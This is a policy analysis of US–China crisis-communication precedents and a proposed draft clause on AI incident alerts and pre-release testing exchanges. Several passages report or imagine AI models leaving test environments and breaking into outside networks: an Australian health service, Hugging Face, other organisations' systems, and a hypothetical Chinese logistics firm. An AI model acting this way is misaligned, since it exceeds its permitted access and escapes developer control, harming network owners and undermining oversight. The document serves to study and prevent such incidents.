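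The events of 1983 are better evidence because the thaw was over by then. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet Navy interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. The Americans protested through the agreement's procedure, and the interference stopped. At the next annual review, Soviet officers worked hard to repair the damage. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

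INCSEA helped less where the two governments disagreed about the law. It applies only on the high seas, and it could not settle whether American warships had a right of passage close to Crimea, where Soviet ships rammed two of them in early 1988. But at that summer's review the senior American admiral agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such voyages were needlessly provocative, and he then advised Washington to back off. The governments resolved the legal question in 1989.

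Alberque and colleagues count only three missed annual INCSEA meetings, in 1994, 2004 and 2014. They suggest the agreement has lasted because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which partly shields it from politics. The SI Dialogue, by contrast, grew out of trade talks. A yearly meeting of the people who test AI systems would be closer to INCSEA.

Such a meeting would still lack two advantages the navies had. First, an admiral who promised better behaviour could order it, whereas private companies own most frontier models, so an official may first need a company's cooperation or new legal powers. Second, the other ship's crew always witnesses a near-collision, but an AI failure inside a laboratory may have no foreign witness. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network, the hospital can complain but may struggle to prove where the agent came from.

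### Similar rules between the United States and China

China resisted an agreement modelled on INCSEA, arguing that it would wrongly imply that the two countries were hostile. In 1998 the defence ministries instead signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which commits them to an annual meeting but contains no rules for ships. Ten rounds of talks produced two non-binding memoranda in 2014. One set out how ships should behave when they meet, and a 2015 supplement extended it to aircraft. The other covered notifying each other of major military activities, but did not require either side to do so.

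The written rules for encounters now resemble INCSEA's, but Alberque and colleagues report that incidents initiated by Chinese ships and aircraft have increased sharply over the past decade, and that China refuses to apply the rules in waters where it claims sovereignty. In 2019, China turned down one of two meetings proposed under the 1998 agreement. It postponed the meetings indefinitely in 2021 and cut off all defence contacts in August 2022. The meetings resumed in 2024. The hotlines between the two countries have a similarly uneven history. Much of this account comes from Pentagon reports to Congress, and Beijing would describe the encounters differently.

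The similar rules produced different results mainly because the parties wanted different things. The Soviet and American navies wanted to sail the world's oceans freely and without collisions. China does not want American warships near its coast. A risk of collision may help keep them away, and Alberque and colleagues think Chinese officials fear that safer encounters would make the Americans bolder.

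*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article that opposes such a treaty, also objects that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the Chinese law-enforcement ships, fishing trawlers and small cargo vessels responsible for most of the harassment. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* is more hopeful and suggests that negotiating a binding agreement would force the two sides to face their different readings of the law of the sea. McKinney points to the bargain that ended the Black Sea dispute in 1989, in which Moscow acknowledged the right of passage and Washington acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right.

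An AI agreement could easily repeat the trawler problem, because a promise about models that governments operate would leave out the companies that build and release most models. The conflict of aims is less serious for AI accidents, because neither government gains when the other mistakes an accident for an attack. That conflict would return if either government came to see a safety rule as the other's way of slowing it down.

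### Notice of missile launches, 1987 and 1988

When a country tests a long-range missile, a rival may mistake the test for an attack. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in each capital, where translators and specialists would exchange the notices that existing agreements required. In May 1988 they agreed to give notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile as well.

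The text is barely a page long, and the U.S. Department of State has published it with a short official history. The side planning a launch must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The notice stays valid for four days. If Moscow announces a launch for 10 March and bad weather delays it until the 12th, Moscow need not send another message. It also need not report a cancellation.

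The sender does not have to give the purpose of the test or the type of missile, which became part of the notice only under a 1991 arms treaty. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean, so the notice does not reveal where the submarine is. The sender also chooses how large an impact area to declare.

This promise can be checked because both countries already operate early-warning systems that detect missile launches. The receiving side compares each notice with its own sensor data, so it would detect an unannounced launch or a missile that flew outside the declared area. In terms of the three tests for a promise, a country gains almost nothing by hiding a launch, and checking reveals almost nothing that the other side could use in a war.

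Even a simple agreement can be delayed for years if one side ties it to a harder one. President Ronald Reagan first proposed notice of all such launches in 1982, but for much of the time that followed, the Soviets refused to separate measures like this from a full arms treaty. The final negotiations took days. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the idea on a Sunday and sent a draft very similar to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed on the Tuesday. The similar drafts came out of the treaty talks.

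Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to missile launch notifications since 1988. Russia says it kept sending them after 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It also gave notice in 2024 before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, and neither side has accused the other of breaking the launch agreement since then. This record suggests that both sides have complied, but it isn't conclusive because most information about compliance is confidential.

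In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious arrangement, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the two sides disagreed about missile defence, funding, liability for accidents and taxes. Such a centre might also have helped with launches by third countries, which the bilateral 1988 agreement did not cover. In 1995, for example, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American attack. An AI incident could likewise begin with a developer or criminal group in a third country.

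China agreed with Russia in 2009 to give notice of missile launches but has avoided a similar agreement with the United States, possibly because American intelligence would then know when to watch. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit said the United States was prioritizing a mechanism for launch notices. The equivalent paragraph in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) mentions further talks on notification but leaves out missiles. China did notify the United States before it fired a missile into the Pacific in 2024, so it seems willing to give notice case by case.

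For AI, the form of the 1988 agreement is easier to copy than the means of checking it. Two governments could use a short message with fixed fields, permanent staff at each end and a year's notice before either withdraws. They could announce planned events that might look hostile, such as a large exercise in which AI agents attack a test network. But while a public release is visible even without a notice, internal deployment, unlike a missile launch, may leave no sign that a foreign government could recognise. Armies also know when they are about to fire their own missiles, but a government knows about a company's internal deployment only if the company tells it. Each government would therefore need a domestic reporting rule before it could promise notice.

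### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for the commercial benefit of companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. Unlike the AI statements of 2026, the American and Chinese texts matched almost word for word. Both governments also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for problems with those requests. Neither text explained how to decide whether a theft had broken the pledge. Mussington (2015) pointed out this gap within months in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*.

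The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 hit American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the firm counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

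These counts measure only indirectly whether the pledge was kept. They include break-ins whether or not the thief wanted to help a company. They also include only the break-ins FireEye could see, so a hacker who became more careful would look the same as one who had stopped. FireEye also saw 13 groups still breaking into corporate networks after the pledge.

In 2018 American agencies described China's conduct differently. US counterintelligence found that Chinese activity continued, but "at lower volumes" than before the 2015 pledge, according to Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said About Chinese Economic Espionage*. A March report by the US Trade Representative, quoted in Asia Times, concluded that China was still hacking American firms for their trade secrets in violation of the agreement. In July the State Department was still "monitoring" compliance,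 according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November the Trade Representative said the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The British government, which had its own 2015 agreement with Beijing, accused a hacking group of acting for China's Ministry of State Security and said that parts of the Chinese government were not upholding the commitment.

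Some of these findings are compatible, because theft could have grown during 2018 and still been below its 2014 level. The Trade Representative was also building a legal case for tariffs, so it had a reason to stress violations. But the wording of the pledge made disagreement likely. FireEye saw hackers collect files on navigation software that could serve an army or a manufacturer, and it could not tell whether the theft was military or commercial without knowing who eventually used the files. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) makes the same point about stolen weapons designs, which help a country's defence and earn money for the manufacturer. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found little evidence of blatant breaches of the pledge as worded, and suggests that the word "knowingly" had encouraged Beijing to make its role easier to deny.

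The cause of the decline is just as uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015 United States China Cyber Agreement* says the threat of American sanctions seemed to have produced the pledge. But the pledge cannot explain most of the fall in hacking, which FireEye dates from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had just indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption. Adam Segal, quoted in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, says many Chinese hackers had been using official equipment after hours for private gain.

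*U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) combines these explanations. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the pledge, conceded that hacking had fallen and suggested that American exposure of it had helped Xi by showing him what his subordinates were doing. This explanation fits the timing best, and it means that publishing evidence may have achieved more than the pledge did. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports a less generous view, that China had changed its tactics, probably only for a while.

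The pledge resembles an AI agreement in that private companies held most of the evidence and software was the means of harm. A post on Lawfare, a national-security law site, argues that such companies can encourage compliance by showing the overall trend, so that a few ambiguous cases do not dominate the debate. Outside experts could do something similar for publicly released AI models or for attacks that victims report, but not for models that a developer uses only internally. Chinese officials might also discount an American firm's figures, so the two governments would do better to agree in advance whose evidence they will accept.

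A drafter would want to avoid words such as "knowingly" and "with the intent", but no government can promise that none of its companies or citizens will ever misuse AI. The less famous part of the 2015 text, on responding to requests for help, suggests a way around this, because a government that asks for help knows whether and when it received an answer. An AI agreement could require each government to reply within a fixed time when told by the other that a model or agent on its territory is causing harm, and then to say what it has done. After receiving such a report, a government could no longer claim that it did not know about the harm.

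## Writing a clause on incident alerts

The incident channel is the only working arrangement on AI that both governments promised in September 2026. It could keep one country from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack, much as the launch notices of 1988 help prevent such mistakes with missiles. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal behind the channel left out chip export controls.

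Officials have since filled few of the gaps that the September texts left on staffing and thresholds. EconoTimes noted in mid-November that public statements also leave out what each side should do after an alert. Yang's opinion article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no technical staff behind it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Xi called for communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the channel.

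### How existing lines have performed

The two countries have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Neither has been reliable. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Pacific Forum (2022) puts the delay at 24 hours and adds that nobody used the presidential line. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, eventually found her counterpart, who was visiting Argentina. By her account, quoted in Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*, she had the Argentines take a phone to him at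 a barbecue.

A call on the defence link normally requires 48 hours' notice. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes four stages: notifying the other side, agreeing to talk, fixing a time and talking. But the militaries' own rules waive the notice in a crisis, so slow procedure can't fully explain why calls failed in 2022 and 2023. In August 2022, when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, neither the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the country's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that Austin asked for a call within hours and the Chinese minister declined. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington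 had "not created the proper atmosphere". The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* contrasts this with US–Russian communication that same month, when Washington warned Moscow of President Joe Biden's secret trip to Kyiv a few hours before he left.

The defence link has worked at least once. In autumn 2020 Milley used it to assure a worried Chinese general that the United States was not about to attack.

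Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons for the silences. Chinese leaders fear that hotlines, like rules for encounters at sea, make the Americans bolder. Lower-ranking officials will not speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Beijing can also use silence to show anger and put pressure on the caller. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Beijing answers only when it fears escalation.

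If that is right, Beijing would probably want to hear about an AI intrusion that looked like the start of an attack. But Belgrade may be the closer parallel. Washington had done the damage there and was calling to explain, and Beijing did not want to be seen accepting an apology. Washington would be in the same position if an American model broke into a Chinese network, so an alert should be useful even when nobody in Beijing is willing to talk.

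A written message can do that. Freeman and McFarland take up researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior official could send that acknowledgment without committing the government to anything. The one Chinese hotline that the Jamestown Foundation describes as working immediately in a crisis also operates at a low level, between Chinese and Indian battalions and brigades on their disputed border.

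### Designs for the channel

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, sets out a detailed design. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published it after the May summit. It proposes a channel between the two countries alone, because they lead in frontier AI and additional members would bring competing agendas. Alerts would be voluntary, and the channel would only carry information. It would cover misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental effects across borders. The two sides would use other channels for attacks that one attributes to the other's government, intelligence exchanges and disputes over AI policy. They would formally recognise the channel, renew it periodically and perhaps widen it later. They would also exchange routine messages on it, so that they had practice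 using it before an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already runs the US nuclear risk reduction centre, and CAISI would supply technical knowledge and contacts with developers. The Foreign Ministry could lead for China with support from the CAC, or the CAC could lead, which would put technical staff closer to the line.

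A clause could divide use of the channel into three tiers, with regular exchanges between specialists, formal alerts about particular events, and consultation when one country cannot contain an event alone. These tiers draw on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority.

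An earlier and broader proposal, Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), would include military systems and would accept either a new line or an agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. The proposal draws on the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents. Ruhl suggests that the two countries might also announce major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. Those additions would make the agreement much harder to reach, because such notices would show a rival how advanced a country's AI was. But a drafter should extend the clause beyond each country's own models. Otherwise it would not cover the warning in one of Ruhl's examples, where China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of a system that is now trying to get into critical infrastructure.

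Civilian hosts would also struggle to explain why an American military drone had lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, another of Ruhl's examples. A later IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, leaves military AI in the physical world to existing defence channels. It would make the alerts part of a standing dialogue in which the two countries agree on definitions, routinely share information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Industry representatives would join its working groups. This would partly address the lack of private-sector involvement, which Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher quoted in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), sees as a gap in the official plan. Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime agreement as their model for a lasting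 dialogue, although China suspended meetings under that agreement for long periods.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the American Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they need an emergency line. The institute's earlier paper, *CATALINK China* (2024), observes that China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral messages when it is truly worried about escalation. This preference supports sending alerts bilaterally and not publishing them as they arrive.

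All these proposals leave room for a simple alert, and even opponents of AI limits might accept one. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against signing anything that could lead to enforceable limits on AI, but it counts crisis channels among the things that would not constrain American development. Deciding whether alerts should be voluntary is harder. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but if one side stayed silent, the other could not tell whether it had broken a promise or simply decided not to call. A reasonable compromise is a firm political commitment to report a very short list of events, with each government free to decide whether to report anything else.

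### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition sensibly excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines, but it also excludes some events that could cause a diplomatic crisis.

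EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. The following month, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. If the first incident had involved a Chinese ministry, there might have been a serious risk that Beijing would take it for espionage, even with no damage to report.

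*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how often rules miss such cases because they apply only after harm occurs. It compares its own eight criteria with the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated memo, provides another set of numbers. The table applies each rule to a model that enters a foreign company's network during a test and does no known damage.

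| Rule | Main trigger | Would it require or prompt an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | For most events, actual harm; its numerical thresholds are more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No, unless the model deceived its developer to escape controls |
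| The undated memo | More than one person killed or seriously harmed, losses over $200,000, or critical infrastructure breached or disrupted for over an hour | Only if the company runs critical infrastructure |
| Gomez and colleagues | Loss of developer control, among other triggers, whether or not harm has followed | Yes |

The two dollar thresholds differ by a factor of 5,000, which suggests that money is a poor basis for this clause. A small loss at a power company may matter more to the other government than a large one at a shop.

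Gomez and colleagues base their immediate triggers on public health rules. The World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues argue that early reporting makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. The last condition fits the test case well. The developer knows what its model did but not what happened inside the foreign network, while the victim sees an intruder but does not know where it came from.

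They tried their criteria on ten incidents, some with invented variations. Five qualified for international escalation and two for a lesser alert, while three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, led to no international response. Ten cases are too few to show how the criteria would perform in general, but they did show that judging events one at a time can hide a pattern. EU rules address this by requiring financial firms to combine incidents with the same cause. A clause should do the same, so that one faulty agent affecting 30 Chinese companies would count as a single large incident instead of 30 trivial ones.

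The clause should exclude slow, widespread harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of emotional harm from chatbots, which is always present somewhere and always crosses borders. An alert triggered by such harm would never end, so the SI Dialogue is a better place to discuss it.

This leaves two triggers for an alert. A government should send one when a frontier model that its developer is testing or using internally has left the developer's control and entered, or tried to enter, a network in the other country. It should also send one when any AI system, including a third country's, is disrupting an essential service in the other country or seems about to. Restricting the first trigger to developers' own testing and use excludes the many ordinary cases where a customer's AI agent accesses a system it shouldn't. The theft of model weights could be a third trigger, but it raises separate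 problems of secrecy and belongs with the clause on non-state actors.

### Who sends it, and how fast

Incident alerts should go between two staffed desks, each of which informs its own leaders. A direct line between Bessent and He would let either act at once, but they also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay a message about a runaway AI agent. Neither could be expected to interpret a server log or to be available at all hours.

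Chinese practice makes the receiving desk's powers especially important. If an official needs the leadership's permission to confirm that a message has arrived, the sender will not know for days whether anyone has read it. The clause should therefore authorise the desk in advance to acknowledge receipt and pass technical details to the affected organisation before any political reply.

The memo proposes a 48-hour limit for reports. That may be fast enough for a product fault, but an AI agent could enter many more networks in two days. A better rule would require a report within two hours if the incident is continuing or the sender can't rule that out, and within twelve hours if it has clearly ended. Both periods should begin when the sender's desk learns of the incident. Any promise of notice also requires a domestic reporting rule, which would have to set a separate deadline for companies.

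### What the message contains and leaves out

A useful first message covers what happened, when, which networks the model reached, whether it is still active, what the developer has done and what remains unknown. Listing the unknowns matters because the sender will know very little in the first hours, and officials who think they need the full story will send the alert too late.

The sender can leave out the model's name, its design, the purpose of the test and most of what the test revealed about its abilities. Deciding what to say about how the model got in is harder. If it used a previously unknown software flaw, the victim needs to know about the flaw to keep other intruders out. But the same flaw may exist in American hospitals and power stations, and telling the Chinese government would also tell its intelligence services. One solution is to tell the victim which machine to disconnect,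 report the flaw to the company that makes the software, and give the other government the details once a fix exists. This would leave the victim less well informed for a few days, and Beijing might reasonably object.

Statements about intent cause a different problem. Washington would like to write that no American agency was involved, but if it did so in every innocent case, leaving the statement out once would effectively admit involvement. Governments that spy on each other are unlikely to accept it as a required field. The message can instead report what the developer says about its own intentions, which Beijing can weigh as it likes.

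After the first message, the sender would provide updates until the incident is over, then give a final account of the cause and the repairs. At their next session, the two delegations could review all alerts and any incidents that became public without an alert.

### A worked case

Suppose an event like the one in Australia happens in China. An American developer is testing a model's security skills when the model leaves the test environment and enters the internal network of a Chinese logistics company. The hours in this example are invented.

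| Hour | What happens | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model enters the company's network | Nothing, since neither government knows |
| 9 | The developer notices, stops the model and saves its logs | Nothing, though a domestic rule could start the developer's deadline here |
| 12 | The company finds an intruder, traces it to American servers and tells the CAC | Beijing may send a query |
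| 14 | The developer identifies the network's owner and tells CAISI, which informs the American desk | The two-hour limit begins, because a second copy of the model may still be running |
| 16 | The American desk sends its first alert | The sender has met the limit |
| 17 | The Chinese desk acknowledges receipt and says nothing more | The receiver has met its one-hour limit |
| 18 | The CAC gives the company the listed times and addresses, and they match its logs | The company can disconnect the right machines |
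| 22 | Beijing asks whether the model copied any data | The American desk has 24 hours to answer |
| 40 | The American desk reports that the model copied two files of delivery schedules and that no second copy exists | This serves as both the answer and the daily update |
| Day 30 | The American desk sends a final account | The next dialogue session reviews the case |

The message at hour 16 might read:

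> This is a first alert. An American developer has told us that an AI model left its test environment during a security exercise and entered a network registered to a company in Guangdong. The entry began at 01:10 UTC today. The developer stopped the model at 10:05 UTC and says it did not intend the model to leave the test environment. We do not know whether the model copied data or whether another copy is still running. The attached list gives the addresses the model used and the times of each connection. We suggest the company disconnect the two machines marked on the list. We will write again by 17:10 UTC tomorrow, or sooner if we learn more.

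For the four hours between the company's discovery and the alert, Chinese officials know only that someone using American servers has broken into a logistics company. That would probably cause little alarm on an ordinary day, but during a confrontation over Taiwan, when logistics networks matter to an army, someone in Beijing might propose retaliating in kind. The alert would give cautious officials evidence against that proposal, though it would not settle the matter.

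A query from the victim's government at hour 12 could shorten the gap. The American desk would have nothing to report yet, but it could ask the major developers whether any of them was running a test. The developer had stopped its model three hours earlier, so it might answer by phone within minutes. The clause should therefore allow the victim's government to start the exchange.

### How the clause could fail

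The most likely failure is that the government never learns of the incident. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would set up the channel now and improve reporting alongside it. In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale. Existing rules often concern something else. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a 2023 Chinese rule that requires providers of deepfake services to report illegal or harmful synthetic content to the CAC. It also lists promises by Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share information with governments when a model reaches certain levels of capability. Neither the rule nor the promises would necessarily cover an agent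 that escapes from a test.

Public reporting is even more uneven. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies but none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Washington would therefore probably have few independent ways to notice a missing Chinese alert. Beijing may be better informed, since Chinese companies may tell their regulator things they don't publish.

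A government may also know about an incident and keep quiet. In the worked case, an alert would reveal to Beijing that an American model can get into a real company's network without help, and that its developer failed to contain it. It would also create a written record that the victim might use in court. The governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of fault, much as aviation authorities investigate near-accidents without assigning blame. That would help between the governments, but it would not bind a judge. The best incentive to report is probably the risk of exposure, because the victim may trace the intrusion anyway, and a government that kept quiet will then be suspected of something worse than carelessness.

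Officials who receive an alert may suspect a trick, since a spy whose operation had been discovered would also call it an accident. Beijing can check the alert's list of addresses and times against logs, but a match would prove only that the sender knew about the intrusion, not that it was unintended. An alert should therefore not protect anyone from investigation. Officials would be more suspicious if the alert urged a Chinese developer to shut down a model, because this could look like a call to slow AI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says Beijing has dismissed such calls. The sender should describe the danger and suggest only simple technical steps, such as disconnecting a machine, leaving any other remedy to the Chinese authorities.

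Too many alerts would also undermine the channel, though less visibly. If a desk received 20 alerts a week and only five a year required action, more than 99 percent would need no response, and the staff would soon stop reading them carefully. The memo's threshold of $200,000 might well have this effect. A very high threshold is also risky, because a line that nobody uses for two years may not work when someone needs it. Regular summaries of lesser incidents and frequent test messages would give the staff practice without adding urgent alerts.

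China's old complaint about hotlines could apply to incident alerts too. If American companies knew that a prompt alert would excuse a break-in, they might take less care to isolate their tests. The yearly record offers some protection, because a developer that appeared in it three times would struggle to describe each case as an accident.

### Sample wording

The following text assumes a political commitment without legal force. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

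> 1. "Super intelligence" in the American text and "artificial intelligence" in the Chinese text refer to the same technology.
>
> 2. Each government will alert the other when it learns that (a) a frontier model being tested or used internally by a developer on its territory has acted outside the developer's control and entered, or tried to enter, a computer network in the other country; or (b) any AI system, whatever its origin, is disrupting an essential service in the other country or is likely to do so soon. Case (a) does not require evidence of harm. Events with the same cause within 30 days count as one incident.
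>
> 3. Each government will name a civilian agency to staff a contact desk at all hours. The desks will exchange a test message every week and a summary of lesser incidents every three months.
>
> 4. The sending desk will issue a written alert, in English and Chinese, within two hours of learning of an incident that is or may be continuing, and within twelve hours of learning of one that has ended. The receiving desk will acknowledge the alert within one hour and needs no further permission to do so.
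>
> 5. The alert will state what happened and when, which networks the system reached, whether it is still active, what the developer has done and what the sender does not know. The sender may withhold the model's name, its design and the purpose of any test. It will not withhold information that the owner of an affected network needs to stop the intrusion.
>
> 6. Either government may ask whether an AI system on the other's territory is causing harm. The other will reply within 24 hours, even if only to say that it does not yet know.
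>
> 7. The sender will provide an update every 24 hours until the incident is over and a final account within 30 days. The next session of the dialogue will review all alerts, and all known incidents that should have led to one.
>
> 8. An alert is not an admission of fault and does not prevent either government from investigating. Neither government will publish the other's alerts without its consent. The absence of an alert is not evidence that no incident has occurred.
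>
> 9. This clause does not cover acts that either government attributes to the other. Neither government will suspend the contact desks because of a dispute on another subject.

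## Writing a clause on testing models before release

Testing before release lets a developer find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard while it can still hold the model back, whereas an incident alert comes after the model has caused trouble. Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices on such tests, but Beijing has not publicly promised to do so. "Best practices" could mean anything from a list of topics to a joint experiment, so a clause has to specify what each side would hand over.

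### Five things the two sides could exchange

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four dangers for a country that works with a rival on AI safety. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might reveal secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also let the rival do damage directly, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

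Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on written protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, while evaluations may involve secrets about weapons, networks and the models themselves. A clause on testing includes both, because a list of risks is close to a protocol and a joint test is an evaluation. The table lists exchanges from least to most revealing.

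| What the sides exchange | What it does for safety | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of the risks each side tests for | Helps each side notice what it has overlooked | Priorities, and perhaps blind spots |
| Test procedures | Helps each side improve its own tests and interpret the other's | Possibly, ways to get more out of a model |
| Thresholds for withholding a model | Makes clear whether a bad result would change anything | What each side considers dangerous, and a hint of what a withheld model can do |
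| Summary results | Warns of dangers that similar models may share | How capable a particular model is |
| A joint exercise on a shared model | Reveals whether both teams get the same answer from the same test | The testers' skill, and sometimes access to the model |

A list of the risks each country tests for is easy to share. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, such as defective code. If one country also tested whether a model could evade human control and the other didn't, the second would learn of a gap in its own testing. But a list reveals little about the quality of the testing, since "biology" could mean asking a model ten questions about viruses or spending a month watching it help laboratory staff.

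Testing procedures specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. They may also include elicitation, which means techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some products. An elicitation technique used in testing can therefore also help a developer make its model more capable.

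The test questions are also sensitive because a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. If the questions end up in a model's training data, its score will rise even if its ability doesn't. The two sides would do better to exchange the design of a test and a few retired questions, and keep the current questions secret.

The safest procedures to start with are those for containing the test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A test of hacking ability can thus cause the kind of event that an incident alert would cover. Advice on isolating test networks would make such accidents less likely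 without making any model more capable.

A threshold ties a test result to a release decision. A developer might promise not to publish the weights of a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than half of its attempts. Without such a rule, a company could release a model even after testers found a danger. But if Beijing knew the rule and saw an American company hold a model back, it could guess what the model could do. Describing the threshold in general terms would reveal less than giving exact numbers.

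Timing matters most for summary results. A rival can learn from an unreleased model's results how far ahead the developer is, whereas after a public release it can often run its own tests. Results shared after release come too late to stop it, but they can still influence how the other country tests its next model.

A joint exercise would be the most sensitive item if the shared model were new and secret. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner with access to the model or the testing system could compromise either. Two teams can avoid this by choosing an old open-weight model and running it on their own computers. This would reveal less than sharing a page of results on an unreleased model.

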